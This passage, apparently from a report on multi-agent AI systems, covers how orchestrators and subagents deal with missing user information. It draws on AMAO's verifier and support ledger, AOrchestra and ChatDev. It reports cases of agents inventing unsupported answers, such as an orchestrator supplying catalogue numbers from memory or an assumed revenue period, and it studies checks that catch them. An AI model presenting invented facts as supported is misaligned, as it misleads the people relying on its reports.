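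Another approach is to check whether the available text already answers the question. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents AMAO, a system that turns descriptions of planning problems, such as how much a factory should produce with limited labour, into mathematical models. The researchers planted errors and omissions in the descriptions and worded them as a forgetful or poorly informed colleague might. One agent proposes a corrected description. A second agent, the verifier, reads only the original and decides whether it supports exactly one correction for each flaw. If it doesn't, a third agent questions the user.

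Of 414 test descriptions, 323 lacked information that only the user could supply. The verifier correctly sent 286 of these to the user but let unsupported corrections through in the other 37. Of the remaining 91 descriptions, it accepted 57 and sent 34 to the user needlessly. Compared with asking the user about every description, it avoided 94 consultations, 37 of which were needed.

The researchers estimated the effect on the final solutions by combining stored results from separate runs. Without questions, 47.1% of the solutions were correct, compared with 73.2% when the verifier decided when to ask and 76.8% with perfect decisions. The estimate assumes that needless questions don't harm the result, but the experiments with forced questions in *PersonaCUABench* give some reason to doubt this.

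Grouping questions can also reduce interruptions. AMAO's third agent can ask about several facts at once, and it needed an average of 1.81 replies from the user. A version limited to one fact per message repaired 86.7% of the descriptions in a smaller test, while the full version averaged 92.9% over five runs. That difference could be chance, because the full version's results had a standard deviation of 5.8 points. To group questions, an orchestrator would have to hold a subagent's question until others arrive, which works only if the subagent has something else to do in the meantime.

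### Marking what an answer rests on

AMAO also provides the closest test of tracking how well supported an answer is. The simulated user replies in ordinary language and names the record it used, but it doesn't label its answers as certain or doubtful, so the agent asking the questions has to work that out. This agent keeps a ledger in which every missing fact starts as "unknown" and can become "supported", "partial", "conflicting", "unverified" or "unavailable". Before it accepts a fact, it checks the value, the unit, the period and whether the source is authoritative. Each correction to the description must cite the reply that supports it.

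She and her colleagues tested the same 323 incomplete descriptions with six kinds of user. The sample replies in the table show how each kind might answer in the revenue example.

| Kind of user | A first reply of this kind | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | "The current planning memo says full year." | Use the answer |
| Partial | "The memo gives a period, but I've only read part of it." | Ask for the rest |
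| Uncertain | "I think it was the full year." | Ask for a record |
| Wrong record | "Last year's memo says Q2." | Ask for the current memo |
| Conflicting | "One memo says full year and another says Q2." | Ask which one takes precedence |
| Unavailable | "Nobody can get that information." | Stop and escalate |

With the first five kinds of user, the agent produced a fully correct description in 88.9% to 91.6% of cases. The best and worst results differ by about nine descriptions out of 323, so a doubtful first reply had little effect on final accuracy. The paper's combined figure for safe outcomes implies that the agent escalated all 323 cases in which the information was unavailable. It finished 1,599 of the 1,615 cases that it could repair, so it wasn't simply quick to give up.

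These results are encouraging, but the simulated user made the agent's job easier. Except in the "unavailable" cases, the user always had the right record and supplied it after suitable follow-up questions. The researchers also told the system which descriptions needed questions, and a model from the same family as the agent judged the repairs. Of the 1,599 descriptions the agent declared complete, 134 failed. The agent had recovered 97.9% of the missing facts, so many of those failures probably occurred because it damaged other parts of the description. In a smaller test without the instructions to preserve existing content, the agent recovered 99.4% of the facts but got only 84% of the descriptions right.

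A subagent could treat its orchestrator's replies in the same way. If the orchestrator wrote "Analyze full year revenue", the subagent would record the period as unverified and ask where it came from. An orchestrator that labelled its own replies would save that extra exchange. The original answer could take any of these forms:

| Status | The orchestrator's reply | What the subagent can do |
|---|---|---|
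| Sourced | "Full year. The user's first message asks for 'annual revenue'." | Analyse the year and cite the message |
| Flagged assumption | "Use the full year for now. This is a guess, because the user named no period." | Analyse the year, state the assumption at the top of the report and make the period easy to change |
| Unknown | "I don't know. Neither the request nor the project file gives a period, so I'm asking the user." | Clean the data while it waits |

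Labels like these add a sentence to each reply. The source is more reliable if software fills it in, for the reason given in the booking form example. As for the third row, a prompt can require an agent to admit when it doesn't know something, and the stand-in user in *LexPilot* usually obeyed such a rule. Nobody seems to have reported the same test with an orchestrator.

### Giving the subagent the human's own words

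*AOrchestra* includes the human's question in its subagents' prompts for research and command-line tasks, but not for software repairs. For research tasks, it also tells each subagent to concentrate on its own assignment, presumably so that it doesn't try to do the whole job.

The paper compares three ways of passing earlier findings to a subagent, using 50 research questions, but it doesn't test what happens when a subagent loses the original question. The subagent got either no earlier context, everything the orchestrator had, or a selection. The published average scores are 86%, 84% and 96%, respectively. But the scores for each difficulty level work out at 84%, 84% and 92%, which would make the selection better by only four questions. Either way, passing on everything was no better than passing on nothing, perhaps because irrelevant material distracted the subagent. The original request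 is usually short, so including it should carry less of that risk than copying a whole conversation.

In one recorded run, the human wanted to know how many figures in a museum's set of zodiac animals had a visible hand. In its first brief, the orchestrator suggested catalogue numbers from memory. The subagent looked them up and reported that they belonged to unrelated works, and the orchestrator told the next subagent not to use them. The subagent could catch this error by checking the museum's online catalogue, but there is no such source for a principal-only question.

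The human's original wording can't settle a principal-only question either, but it can help the subagent notice an unsupported answer. Suppose the human wrote, "Have someone go through the revenue figures," and the orchestrator tells the subagent to analyse the full year. A subagent that has both messages can see that the request doesn't mention a period. The human may have named one in a later message, so the subagent can't be certain that the orchestrator made it up, but it has a reason to ask for the source or to flag the period in its report.

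The original request would help more in a case like *The Night We Met*, because a subagent with the user's full list could have looked up the other titles, noticed they were all novels and questioned the word "song".

### Changing roles and adding checks

Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev, the system in which pairs of agents write software. The agent playing the chief product officer had sometimes ended discussions without the agreement of the agent playing the chief executive. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the task success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check of the program against the high-level goal raised it by 15.6%.

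Both trials measured whether the programs worked, not whether agents had invented requirements. Changing the roles determines which agent makes a decision, but the chief executive is also a language model with no access to the user, so it can't supply a missing detail either.

Checking has a different limitation, which is that it can miss invented answers. In the earlier example of the savings calculator, suppose the programmer adds the invented answer, monthly compounding, to the requirements. The program would then match the requirements and pass a reviewer's check. It would also pass a comparison with the user's description, which doesn't mention compounding. The check would catch a program that calculated loan payments instead of savings, which is the kind of error that a high-level goal can reveal.

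To catch the invented requirement, the reviewer has to check where each requirement came from. AMAO's verifier does something similar when it reads the original description without seeing the proposed corrections. This separation helps because an unsupported correction can look convincing and is often right. The largest model that She and colleagues trained to propose corrections fixed 80.4% of the errors that the descriptions gave no certain way to fix. A reviewer who looked for sources should have questioned all of those fixes, even though a reviewer who knew the right answers would have approved them. Similarly, a reviewer looking for the source of "full year" would find only the orchestrator's own message.
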